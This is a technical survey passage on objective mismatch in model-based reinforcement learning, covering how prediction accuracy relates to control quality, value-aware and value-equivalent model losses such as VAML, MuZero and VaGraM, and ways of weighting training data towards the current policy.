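Two models with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different controllers. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this by deliberately damaging a cart-pole model. The model began with a return of 176 and a validation log-likelihood of 4.827. An evolutionary search then changed the weights in its last layer, about 1% of all its parameters, to make the return as low as possible, with a large penalty if the likelihood dropped.

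The return fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same as before, except for one peak around time step 25. Accurate models that control poorly therefore exist very close to good ones, but the search was designed to find such a model, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, found a related problem in world models written as code. A language model reads the rules of a game and some sample games, then writes a program that simulates the game, which a conventional search algorithm uses to choose moves. Developers typically accept such a program if it reproduces every transition in a sample of random games.

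The main test uses a small chess-like game with an added rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive when the game reaches 100 moves. The rule decides about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of games between competent players. A program without the rule can score 100% on a test of random games, and it is right about at least 98% of the states its own planner visits. A player using a hand-written version of this program scored 40.4% against a player with the full rules, counting draws as half a win. A player with the full rules scored 49.5% against the same opponent, so omitting the rule lowered the score by 9.1 percentage points.

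How often a test misses such a rule is easy to calculate. If a random game triggers the rule with probability $r$ and the test uses $N$ independent random games, then

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{cost of missing the rule} \times (1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.0253$ and $N = 40$, the test misses the rule 36% of the time. It would take about 180 games to bring that down to 1%. The formula assumes that the program is wrong only if the test never triggers the rule.

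Aguilar Martín also had a language model write 20 programs from a description that left the rule out. In ten cases the sample games happened to include the rule, and all ten programs failed the accuracy test. Of the other ten, nine passed, and those nine lost 15.4 percentage points of win rate. Adding examples of the missing rule, even 54 from real games, didn't help, but adding the rule to the written description fixed the problem immediately.

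Before constructing this example, Aguilar Martín tried small games with complete rules and found no gap. In tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable states found no error that would affect the search. Six other candidate rules, mostly for Connect Four, also failed to produce a gap, because any rule that mattered to a good player came up often in random play.

Where the problem does occur, testing on a little skilled play can catch it. In another purpose-built game, with hidden information, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the error.

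A model with a lower median prediction error can even produce worse control. In *Same World, Different Knowledge*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated quadrotor's model incorrect values for the vehicle's mass and thrust. With correct values, the quadrotor completed 69 of 100 flights. An error of 10% in one direction reduced this to 18, and the opposite error reduced it to 8. The case with 8 completed flights had the lower median prediction error, but its largest prediction errors were greater than those in the case with 18.

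### Re-weighting towards an expert

If some errors matter more than others, training could give more weight to the data where they matter. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* tries a simple version of this idea on the cart and pole. It multiplies the loss on each training point by

$$\omega = c\,e^{-d^*}$$

where $d^*$ is the distance from that point to an expert trajectory of 200 steps. Points on the trajectory have a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 at the edge of the state space.

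Researchers sampled 25 million transitions from the whole state space and built training sets of 10 to 2,500 points. Some sets stayed close to the expert's path, while others covered nearly all of the state space. Re-weighting improved the return when the training set was small, but made the results more variable when it was large. Data that stayed too close to the expert's path led to worse controllers, because the planner is partly random and drifts off the path, so the model also has to be accurate in nearby states.

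The method is impractical because it needs an expert trajectory in advance, and anyone who has one has already solved much of the problem. The paper considers weighting by reward instead, which doesn't need one, but for many tasks this would favour states near the goal and neglect those that lead to it. It suggests estimating the best trajectory and the weights together during training, but leaves this to future work.

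### Realistic behaviour and realistic video

Robots that will work around people often train with simulated people. Developers usually judge these simulations by how closely they resemble recorded human behaviour. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether this resemblance predicts how well a robot learns. They built eight models of highway drivers and six of a person handing over an object. They trained a policy with each model, then evaluated every policy against separately trained versions of all the models in the same domain.

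One study scored each measure of realism by the policy it would have selected, from 0 for the best available policy to 1 for the worst. No measure was reliable across both the handover and highway tasks. The Fréchet distance, a common measure of how similar two distributions are, selected the worst handover model in all 14 configurations tested. On the highway task, its score ranged from 0 to 0.85, depending on how the trajectories were represented.

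Two of the eight test models behind the overall highway score are vehicles that accelerate at random and nearly always crash, so a policy that does well with realistic drivers could lose points for reacting badly to these. Another result avoids this problem. When the test used a standard rule-based driver model, the policy trained with that same model earned an average reward of 26.9, and policies trained with five of the other models earned more. Some of those models crash often, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult but structured behaviour makes for better training. Training with the random vehicles gave poor results. All the test drivers were simulated, so the study doesn't show how the policies would do with real people.

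World models that generate video raise a similar issue because developers often evaluate them by how good the video looks. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these evaluations and concludes that the field has run into objective mismatch again without using the tools earlier researchers developed for it. Few of the papers it reviews measure whether a planner can exploit the model's errors.

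Some newer benchmarks test the model inside a decision loop. *World-in-World* (2025) has agents use different video models to plan in four environments and measures how often they complete their tasks. How well the video responded to the agent's actions mattered more than visual quality, which did not guarantee success. Further training on recorded actions and observations helped more than switching to a better pretrained video generator.

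*WorldArena* (2026) evaluates models on video quality and on their use for generating training data, evaluating policies and planning. The commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but showed limited gains on measures specific to robot tasks. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) also calls visual plausibility a weak proxy for usefulness in control.

These findings mostly concern how the video looks. A model that produces beautiful video but ignores the robot's commands predicts the effects of the robot's actions poorly, so its failure at control is little evidence against the value of accurate prediction in general. *World-in-World* also reports that performance improves predictably with more action data, which suggests that learning the effects of actions more accurately improves control.

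### Cases where accuracy helps, and where it stops helping

One of the strongest positive results comes from *ProWorld* (2026), a video world model for testing robot policies without a real robot. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, success rates inside the model correlated at 0.95 with real success rates. Two competing models, Ctrl-World and Cosmos 3 Nano, reached 0.33 and 0.67.

Adding recordings of failed attempts to the training data barely changed ProWorld's correlation, which was 0.93 without them, but made its predictions less optimistic. According to the fitted line, a policy that never succeeds in reality would appear to succeed about 18% of the time without the failure data and about 11% with it. The policies being evaluated hadn't been trained inside the model. Evaluating a fixed policy is an easier test of a model than training a policy in it, because training can exploit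 the model's errors.

Accuracy can also stop mattering when something else limits performance. Min and colleagues compared four models of the quadrotor, all with correct mass and thrust values, on the same obstacle courses. The models' median position errors after 20 steps were 32.8, 8.2, 6.3 and 2.6 cm, but 68, 69, 69 and 69 of 100 flights succeeded, respectively. However, the quadrotor took 1.4 seconds longer with the least accurate model than with the second on courses it completed with both.

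Many of the failures seem to have come from how the quadrotor perceived obstacles. When the researchers gave the planner the true distances to obstacles, crashes with the second model fell from 21 to 4. But more flights ran out of time, so successes rose only from 69 to 73.

*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests the limit of this effect by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. Value expansion uses a model to improve the targets from which a value function learns. The model simulates $H$ steps from a real state, and the target adds the rewards along the way to the estimated value of the state at the end:

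$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H V(s_H)$$

A longer simulation relies less on the current value estimate and more on the model. Learning with the true dynamics was only slightly faster than with a learned model at the same $H$, which suggests that model errors were not the main obstacle. Each additional step also helped less than the one before, even though the simulation had no errors. A model-free version of value expansion did about as well with less computation. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) confirmed these results in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* and concluded that something other than the model's accuracy must be the bottleneck.

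This is a different problem from objective mismatch, where the model's errors reduce the return and a training loss that moves those errors elsewhere could recover some of it. If even a perfect model barely helps, changing the model's training loss can't help much either. The experiments cover value expansion on continuous control tasks with deterministic dynamics, so they don't rule out larger benefits for planners such as PETS, which depend on the model for every action.

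## Does it help to train the model on value errors instead of likelihood?

Wei and colleagues sort the remedies in the 46 papers they surveyed into four families. Distribution correction re-weights data or rewards to correct for differences between the model and the environment, or between the old policy and the new one. Control-as-inference derives the model's loss and the policy's loss from a single probabilistic objective. Value equivalence trains the model to predict values correctly, even if its state predictions are wrong. Differentiable planning builds the planner into the network, so that training can adjust the model directly for the final goal. Value equivalence is the most common of the four, and some very strong systems use it. But its advantage over likelihood is clearest when the model is too small for its task.

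### Scoring a model by its values

A model that gets the expected value of the next state right leads to the same Bellman updates as the true dynamics, whatever states it predicts. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that fitting a full probabilistic model by likelihood is "an overkill" for this purpose. Their method, value-aware model learning (VAML), measures the error in the expected value instead. For a value function $V$, the error at one state and action is

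$$\ell_V(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]\Big)^2$$

and the loss averages this over the data. In the Left/Right example, the next state is worth 1 after a win and 0 otherwise, so the light has no effect on the loss:

| Model | Log-likelihood | Predicted value of Right (true value 0.7) | Squared value error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
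| A | −0.98 | 0.55 | 0.0225 | Left |
| B | −1.30 | 0.70 | 0 | Right |
| C | −1.71 | 0.99 | 0.0841 | Right |

The value error correctly ranks B first. But C has the largest value error and still leads to the right choice, while A leads to the wrong one. Value error is closer to the program's goal than likelihood is, but it still doesn't measure the quality of the decision, because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike and ignores the 0.6 available from Left.

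Likelihood does limit value errors, but loosely. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard argument, which leads to

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{M}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat M}[V]\big| \;\le\; \max_s |V(s)|\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,\hat M)}$$

For model B, this allows a value error of 0.86, but the actual error is 0. If every state has the same value, any model has zero value error, however poor its likelihood.

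### The worst case over value functions

The loss needs a value function, and the program doesn't have the right one while it is still learning the model. Farahmand and colleagues' first solution was to choose a class $\mathcal F$ of possible value functions and train against the worst of them:

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{V\in\mathcal F}\,\ell_V(s,a)\Big]$$

According to Wei and colleagues, this gave smaller value errors and higher returns than likelihood in a small problem with a deliberately coarse model.

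Asadi and colleagues show that when $\mathcal F$ contains every $C$-Lipschitz function, meaning every function whose value changes by at most $C$ times the distance between two states, the worst-case loss equals $(C\,W)^2$. Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Its main attraction, as Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, is that it still measures how far apart two distributions are when they barely overlap. KL divergence compares probabilities point by point and can be undefined or uninformative in that case.

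The paper also proves that value functions really are Lipschitz under certain conditions. If $K_R$ is the fastest rate at which the reward changes with the state, and $K_M$ is the most that the dynamics stretch distances in one step, then

$$C = \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_M}, \qquad \text{provided } \gamma K_M < 1$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, this permits stretching of about 1% per step, so the proof doesn't cover very unstable systems.

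A more practical problem is that with a large class of value functions, the loss again penalizes errors in irrelevant details. Suppose the distance weights a difference in the win and a difference in the light equally, and $C = 1$. The Wasserstein distance for Right is then 0.15 for model A and 0.40 for model B, which gives losses of 0.0225 and 0.16. Model A again has the lower loss, because the class includes functions that depend on the light. A smaller class would avoid this, but choosing one requires knowing in advance what the value can depend on.

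### Using the current value estimate

In 2018 Farahmand replaced the worst case with the program's own latest estimate $V_k$, in a method called iterative VAML. The program trains the model to match the values that $V_k$ gives to the observed next states, uses the model to compute an improved estimate $V_{k+1}$, and repeats. Since the data contain only one next state for each transition, the loss in practice is

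$$\sum_i \Big(V_k(s'_i) - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)}[V_k(s')]\Big)^2$$

Once the value estimate depends only on the win, the light no longer affects the loss and model B scores better. Farahmand proved error bounds for the method. However, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues point out that the original work did not test whether these bounds lead to a strong algorithm (*Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In their experiments, the loss often failed.

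### Value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues (2020) turned the same idea into a definition, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out. Choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal V$. If the rewards are the same, a model is value equivalent to the environment when

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim \hat M}[V(s')] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim M}[V(s')] \quad \text{for every state, every } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and every } V\in\mathcal V$$

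As the two sets grow, fewer models satisfy the condition, until only the true dynamics remain. In the example, model B is equivalent to the true dynamics for any value function that depends only on the win. Adding a single value function that depends on the light rules out model B.

Grimm and colleagues tested a loss based on this definition on two small grid problems and the cart and pole. They restricted the models' transition matrices to a low rank, which limits how much detail the models can represent. Under tight restrictions, Wei and colleagues report, the loss clearly outperformed likelihood, and performance improved as Grimm's team added value functions to the set. A 2021 follow-up introduced "proper" value equivalence, which considers only functions that are the true values of some policy.

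A value-equivalent model may be useless for a different task. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The state includes a colour that has no effect in the first task. In the second, the colour determines which of two squares is the goal and which is a hazard. When they added noise to the model's predictions of the colour, the agent succeeded 97% of the time in the first task but only 82% in the second. With similar noise in a detail that matters in neither task, it succeeded 97% of the time in both, even though the model's total error was slightly higher. Yu and colleagues conclude that an evaluation should include a "decision contract" specifying the policies, value functions and outcomes for which the model is supposed to be accurate.

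### MuZero

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019. An encoder network turns the current observation into a latent state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. A dynamics network predicts the reward and the next latent state from a latent state and an action. A third network estimates the value of each latent state and which actions are likely to be good. MuZero chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead along many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones.

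To train the model, MuZero encodes a recorded observation, applies the recorded actions one by one inside the model, and compares three predictions with targets at each step:

- the reward, with the reward that actually followed;
- the value, with a target computed from later rewards and value estimates;
- the policy, with the action probabilities that the tree search produced.

Nothing in the loss depends on whether the latent states could reproduce the board or the screen.

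*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) notes that MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, and outperformed model-free methods on Atari games. MuZero had to learn the rules that AlphaZero was given. These results show that a model can support very strong planning without reconstructing observations. But the comparisons are between whole systems that also differ in how they search and what they store, so they don't show how much of the success came from the training loss.

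In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues found, according to Wang and colleagues, that MuZero's learned model is accurate on the trajectories it was trained on but generalises poorly to unseen policies. The definition of value equivalence leads us to expect this, since training constrains the model's values only for the policies that produced the data. Rawat likewise notes that a pure value loss does nothing to keep the model accurate once the policy drifts. This is a serious limitation for planning, which is meant to find a better policy than the one in the data.

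### Misleading values and the value gradient

Voelcker and colleagues' 2022 paper gives two reasons why iterative VAML fails with neural networks.

Training a model on value errors can fail because value estimates are unreliable outside the states they were trained on. An untrained model may predict a next state far from any real one, where the estimated value is arbitrary. If that value happens to equal the value of the true next state, the loss is zero and training does not correct the prediction.

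The second problem is that many different states share the same value. A pole leaning three degrees to the left has the same value as one leaning three degrees to the right, so a model that predicts one instead of the other has no value error. But PETS would then evaluate the second push in a sequence by its effect on a pole leaning the wrong way. When the value estimate is later updated, the wrongly predicted state may no longer have the same value as the true one, and further training may be unable to correct the model's prediction.

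To test this, the researchers trained models of a swinging pendulum on states from the whole state space, using a sequence of value functions saved from a separate model-free learner. A linear model trained with VAML remained stable and had the lowest value error. A small neural network fitted the first value function well but diverged rapidly once the value function changed. It had converged to predicting states the pendulum cannot reach.

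Their solution, value-gradient weighting (VaGraM), uses the value function only at next states that were actually observed. Near such a state, the value error is approximately the slope of the value function times the prediction error. For a deterministic model $f$, this gives the loss

$$\sum_i \Big(\nabla V(s'_i)^\top \big(f(s_i,a_i) - s'_i\big)\Big)^2$$

This still has unwanted solutions, because errors in different parts of the state can cancel. If the value has slopes of 2 and 1 in two dimensions, a prediction that is off by 1 in the first and −2 in the second has a loss of $(2\times1 - 1\times2)^2 = 0$. The final version therefore squares the error in each dimension separately, so that they can't cancel:

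$$\sum_i \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}\Big|_{s'_i}\right)^{2} \big(f_j(s_i,a_i) - s'_{i,j}\big)^2$$

The same prediction now has a loss of $4\times1 + 1\times4 = 8$. (Wei and colleagues print this formula without the square on the slope, but it is needed, since a negative slope would otherwise make larger errors look better.)

The result is squared error with a different weight for each dimension and each transition. As long as the slopes aren't zero, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the observed next state, even if the value estimate is poor. Poor value estimates early in training can therefore put too much weight on the wrong dimensions or transitions, but they don't push the model's predictions towards impossible states.

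Voelcker and colleagues put this loss into MBPO and tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 16 runs per setting. With the standard networks of four layers and 200 neurons per layer, value-gradient weighting and likelihood both reached a return of about 3,200. With two layers of 64 neurons, the likelihood-trained models couldn't keep the robot upright, while value-gradient weighting kept almost all of its original performance.

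They also added irrelevant dimensions that changed in complicated ways. With five of these, both methods did well. With more, the likelihood-trained models got worse, and with 15 the value-gradient models did far better. With 20, neither method could consistently keep the robot stable, because the value function itself couldn't separate the relevant dimensions from the rest with the data available.

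These results fit the explanation that training on likelihood fails when the model uses its limited capacity on irrelevant detail. If the network can represent everything, both losses lead to nearly the same model, so there is little to gain from training on value errors. Weights that depend on the value function also can't help much until it has learned what matters.

### When the model itself is random

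Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found a different problem, which remains even with unlimited data. They show that iterative VAML and MuZero's value loss belong to one family:

$$\Big(\hat V(\hat s_{m}) - \big[r_m + \gamma r_{m+1} + \dots + \gamma^{b-1} r_{m+b-1} + \gamma^b V_{\text{target}}(s_{m+b})\big]\Big)^2$$

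$\hat s_m$ is the state the model predicts after $m$ steps, and $b$ is the number of real rewards included in the target. Setting $b=0$ gives iterative VAML with a single predicted sample, while MuZero uses at least one model step and one real reward. With $m=0$, the loss is ordinary value learning without a model.

The paper calls a loss uncalibrated if minimising it can select a wrong model even when the right one is available. Every sampled loss in this family that trains a model is uncalibrated if the model is stochastic, that is, if it draws its predictions at random.

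Suppose again that Right wins with probability 0.7, and that the model predicts a win with probability $q$. Training draws one outcome from the model and compares it with one real outcome. The squared difference is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so the expected loss is

$$0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

This is lowest at $q=1$, so minimizing the loss selects a model that is certain of winning over one with the correct probability. If the true chance were 0.55, minimizing the loss would still give $q=1$. The program would then predict a reward of 1 from Right and choose it over the sure 0.6, although Right would be worse on average.

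The cause becomes visible when we split the loss into three parts:

$$0.7 - 0.4q = \underbrace{(q-0.7)^2}_{\text{value error}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance of the model's values}} + \underbrace{0.21}_{\text{variance of the real outcome}}$$

The model can't change the last term, but it can reduce the middle one by becoming more certain. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several predictions from the model, estimating the variance they add to the loss, and subtracting it. With two predictions whose values are $V_1$ and $V_2$, and an observed next state whose value is $V'$, the corrected loss is

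$$\Big(\frac{V_1+V_2}{2} - V'\Big)^2 - \frac{(V_1-V_2)^2}{4}$$

Its expected value in the example is $(q-0.7)^2 + 0.21$, which is lowest at $q=0.7$.

MuZero also uses this loss to train its value function, which causes a second bias. Even a perfect stochastic model often draws a different outcome from the one that occurred. Training then pulls the value of a predicted win towards the value of a real loss, and the value of a predicted loss towards that of a real win. If this were the only training signal, both values in the example would end up at 0.7. Subtracting the variance doesn't fully solve this, so the paper recommends using the corrected loss for the model and ordinary value learning for the value function.

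The problem depends on randomness in the model, not in the environment. A deterministic model can avoid it by predicting a single latent state whose value is 0.7. The paper proves that a suitable deterministic model exists even for random environments, if the value function and dynamics are continuous and the state space meets some technical conditions. This supports the common practice of using deterministic latent models, as MuZero does, although the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable one.

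In tests on 1,000 small random decision problems, the corrected loss generally gave the most accurate values, except when the environment was nearly deterministic. The researchers also trained agents on simulated humanoid and dog robots. The correction clearly helped agents trained with the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks, but it made less difference on the dog tasks and for iterative VAML. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. A deterministic model trained with iterative VAML did best on the humanoid tasks.

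These experiments also qualify the poor results from 2022. With a latent model, iterative VAML was stable and did at least as well as the MuZero-style loss, so at least some of the earlier instability seems to have come from predicting raw states with a neural network.

### Adding other predictions back

Most recent systems combine value prediction with another loss. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn policies inside a latent model, relies mainly on reconstruction, while TD-MPC2, a planning agent from Hansen and colleagues (2024), relies on rewards, values and latent states. Rawat describes the losses of all three systems:

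| What trains the model | Dreamer | MuZero | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the observation | Yes | No | No |
| Predicting the reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting the value | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching the next latent state | Yes | No | Yes |
| How the agent uses the model | Trains a policy on imagined experience | Tree search | Replans at every step |

Dreamer does learn a value function, but from imagined experience after the model's predictions, and the value error isn't part of the model's loss. Its model has to represent the whole observation, including details that have no effect on the reward. In TD-MPC2, by contrast, a prediction is good if its reward and value are right and if it matches the encoding of the next observation:

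$$\big\| d(z_t,a_t) - h(s_{t+1}) \big\|^2$$

where $h$ is the encoder, $z_t = h(s_t)$ is the current latent state, and $d$ is the latent dynamics model. Training treats the target $h(s_{t+1})$ as fixed in this term.

TD-MPC2 outperformed DreamerV3 across 104 continuous-control tasks, with models of similar size and the same settings for every task. But TD-MPC2 also plans at every step, while DreamerV3 uses a trained policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. When Hansen and colleagues trained one TD-MPC2 agent on 80 tasks and increased the model from 1 million to 317 million parameters, its average score rose from 16.0 to 70.6. Reconstruction can also work very well. DreamerV3 uses a single configuration for more than 150 tasks and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch.

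The latent-matching term is an auxiliary loss, an extra objective that makes learning easier. Voelcker and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that it lets the model learn useful transitions before the value estimate is any good, which helps when rewards are rare. In their humanoid experiments, iterative VAML was stable without the term but hardly learned the tasks. Predicting the next latent state seems to compensate for the limited information in early value estimates.

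Training the model to match latent states can also work against the value loss. In a random environment, a deterministic model trained this way predicts the average of the possible next latent states. Suppose the next latent state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its value is the square of that number. The expected value is 0.5, but the model predicts a latent state of 0.5, which has a value of 0.25. The two losses agree for every environment only if the value is a linear function of the latent state.

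### Recent attempts to select what matters

We can compare these ideas in Wang and colleagues' grid world, where the researchers know which six of the state's twelve dimensions matter to the task. They tested 55 models, mostly the true dynamics with added noise. Planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total prediction error and −0.84 with error on the six relevant dimensions. Two models with almost the same total error succeeded 97% and 37% of the time.

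The size of this difference is partly built in, since the planner reads only the six relevant dimensions and noise in the others can't affect it. The more surprising result comes from neural networks that they trained with different weights:

| Weights in the training loss | Planning success | Total error | Error on relevant dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| More on key pickups and door openings | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
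| Less on relevant dimensions | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| More on relevant dimensions | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Irrelevant dimensions removed | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |

Giving more weight to the relevant dimensions reduced the error on them, as intended, but planning success fell by more than half. Removing the irrelevant dimensions gave the lowest relevant error and the worst controller. Wang and colleagues explain that this model's simulated trajectories drifted away from its training data. Their error measure missed the problem because it averages over logged behaviour, which gives little information about the states the planner will reach.

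Weighting important events more heavily gave the best average, but its lead over equal weights was within the margin of error. There is still good reason to expect it to help, because a model trained on random play had small average errors but never learned that picking up the key means the agent is carrying it. The model therefore predicted that the door would always stay closed, and the agent never reached the goal.

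These findings show that knowing which dimensions matter isn't enough to design a good loss. In most real tasks those dimensions are also unknown, and when Wang and colleagues tried to estimate them from data, the estimates failed. The findings are consistent with the success of value-gradient weighting on Hopper, where the weights varied between transitions and the benefits appeared only with small networks or many distractors.

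*Model What Matters* (2026) applies selective prediction to language agents, which act by writing text and receive text back from their environment. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict selected parts of the next observation:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{RL}} - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(z_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}{\sum_t |z_{t+1}|}$$

Here $h_t$ is the history, $a_t$ the action, $z_{t+1}$ the selected text and $|z_{t+1}|$ its length in tokens. The weight $w_t$ sets how strongly the agent learns from each target, and $\lambda$ scales the whole prediction loss. This is still a likelihood loss on real observations, so it doesn't require estimating values for states that the model generated. However, it depends on selecting the right text, because if $z_{t+1}$ leaves out an important detail, the loss doesn't penalize the agent for predicting that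 detail badly.

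## Does it help to fit the model to the current policy, or to train both on one objective?

Value-aware losses change how training measures a prediction error. Another approach keeps the ordinary likelihood but gives more weight to transitions that the current policy is likely to produce. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* weighted data by their distance from an expert's path. Designers rarely have such a path in advance, but they always have the current policy. A third approach replaces likelihood with a single objective for both the model and the policy. Both alternatives to value-aware losses have beaten plain likelihood in simulated tasks, but the best-known joint objective worked on robot tasks only after the researchers dropped one of its main terms from the policy's reward.

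### Weighting data by a density ratio

*Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Sivakumar et al., 2023) gives the example of a car learning to drive on a road through rocky terrain. Early in training, the policy is nearly random and the car spends most of its time on the rocks. Later the car stays on the road, but a model trained to maximize likelihood still has to fit all the old data from the rocks.

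Suppose that 90% of the stored transitions come from the rocks, but the current policy spends 95% of its time on the road. A turn of the wheel moves the car sideways 1 metre on the road and an average of 0.2 metres on the rocks. If the model can predict only one number for both surfaces, fitting it to all the data gives 0.28 metres, which is badly wrong on the road.

Weighting the likelihood by the density ratio from Ross and Bagnell's bound corrects for this. If $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{\mathcal D}$ are the frequencies of a state and action under the current policy and in the data, the weight and the training objective are

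$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}, \qquad \max_{\hat M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[w(s,a)\log \hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

In the example, the ratio is $0.95/0.10 = 9.5$ for road transitions and $0.05/0.90 \approx 0.06$ for rock transitions. The weighted fit predicts 0.96 metres, close to the true value on the road.

These densities are unknown in continuous spaces, so researchers often estimate the ratio with a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the policy's recent transitions from the rest of the data. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, its best possible output is $c = d^\pi/(d^\pi+d^{\mathcal D})$, so $w = c/(1-c)$. For a road transition $c$ is about 0.905, which gives the ratio of 9.5. When the two sets of data hardly overlap, the estimate becomes very sensitive to small errors in $c$. For example, outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 give ratios of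 99 and 999.

Researchers who know both policies can avoid the discriminator by multiplying the ratios of their action probabilities, $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_b(a\mid s)$, along a trajectory. Suppose the old policy turned left or right with equal probability and the new one turns right 80% of the time. Each right turn multiplies the weight by 1.6 and each left turn by 0.4. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight is $1.36^T$ after $T$ steps. After 20 steps this is about 470, so 1,000 trajectories give an estimate roughly as precise as two trajectories collected with the new policy would. *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory, but only polynomially for estimates based on $w(s,a)$. This is because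 $w(s,a)$ depends on how often each policy reaches a state, whichever route it took.

### Transition occupancy matching

Ma and colleagues derive their weights from a lower bound on the return. Let $d_M(s,a,s')$ be how often the current policy meets a transition in the real environment, and $d_{\hat M}(s,a,s')$ how often it meets the same transition in the model. If rewards are positive, then up to a constant the log of the expected return is

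$$\log \mathbb{E}_{d_M}[R] = \log \mathbb{E}_{d_{\hat M}}\!\left[\frac{d_M}{d_{\hat M}}R\right] \;\ge\; -\mathrm{KL}\big(d_{\hat M}\,\|\,d_M\big) + \mathbb{E}_{d_{\hat M}}[\log R]$$

The inequality holds because the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The first term on the right is highest when the policy meets the same transitions in the model as in reality, and the model trains on this term. The second is the policy's reward inside the model, and the policy trains on that. (The second term also depends on the model, so this division of labour doesn't maximize the bound as a whole.)

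Measuring the first term directly would require long simulated runs, in which errors compound. Transition occupancy matching (TOM) instead computes weights for data the program already has:

1. A discriminator compares the last 1,000 transitions, which stand in for the current policy, with everything in storage. Its output gives a log density ratio for each transition.
2. A second network learns a value function $\tilde Q$ that treats this log ratio as a reward. It measures relevance to the current policy and has nothing to do with the task's reward. Its purpose is to keep the weights consistent with the fact that a policy can leave a state only as often as it arrives there.
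3. Each transition gets the weight $g\big(\log \text{ratio} + \gamma\,\tilde Q(s',a') - \tilde Q(s,a)\big)$, where $g$ is an increasing function, and the model trains on the weighted likelihood.

The policy then learns from the model as in MBPO, with simulated steps that start from states drawn according to the same weights.

Ma and colleagues first tested TOM on a simple version of the car problem, using a linear model that can represent the road but not the rocks. TOM did far better than MBPO's unweighted fit, but they used an expert trajectory to represent the current policy, which made the weights unusually informative.

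The main test used five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with four runs per task. TOM had the best results overall on four of them, and its advantage was larger where the dynamics were more complex. On Humanoid, the hardest, it collected at least 60% more reward than MBPO. The published curves show the best average return reached so far in training, so a later collapse would not appear in them.

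The researchers also checked whether the method gave more weight to the right data. They built a dataset whose first half was random behaviour and whose second half came from successive stages of an agent's training, and used the fully trained agent as the current policy. The weights were low throughout the first half and began to rise well before the end of the second, so the method does more than favour recent data.

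### Other ways to choose the weights

The simplest alternative is to favour recent data. *Live in the Moment* (2022) describes policy-adapted model learning, which gives every past policy a weight and samples training data by those weights. A setting fixes the current policy's share. According to Wei and colleagues, the other weights depend on an estimate of how far each policy diverges from the current one. The motivation was a finding that models trained on all data equally make larger errors on the newest data than on the data as a whole.

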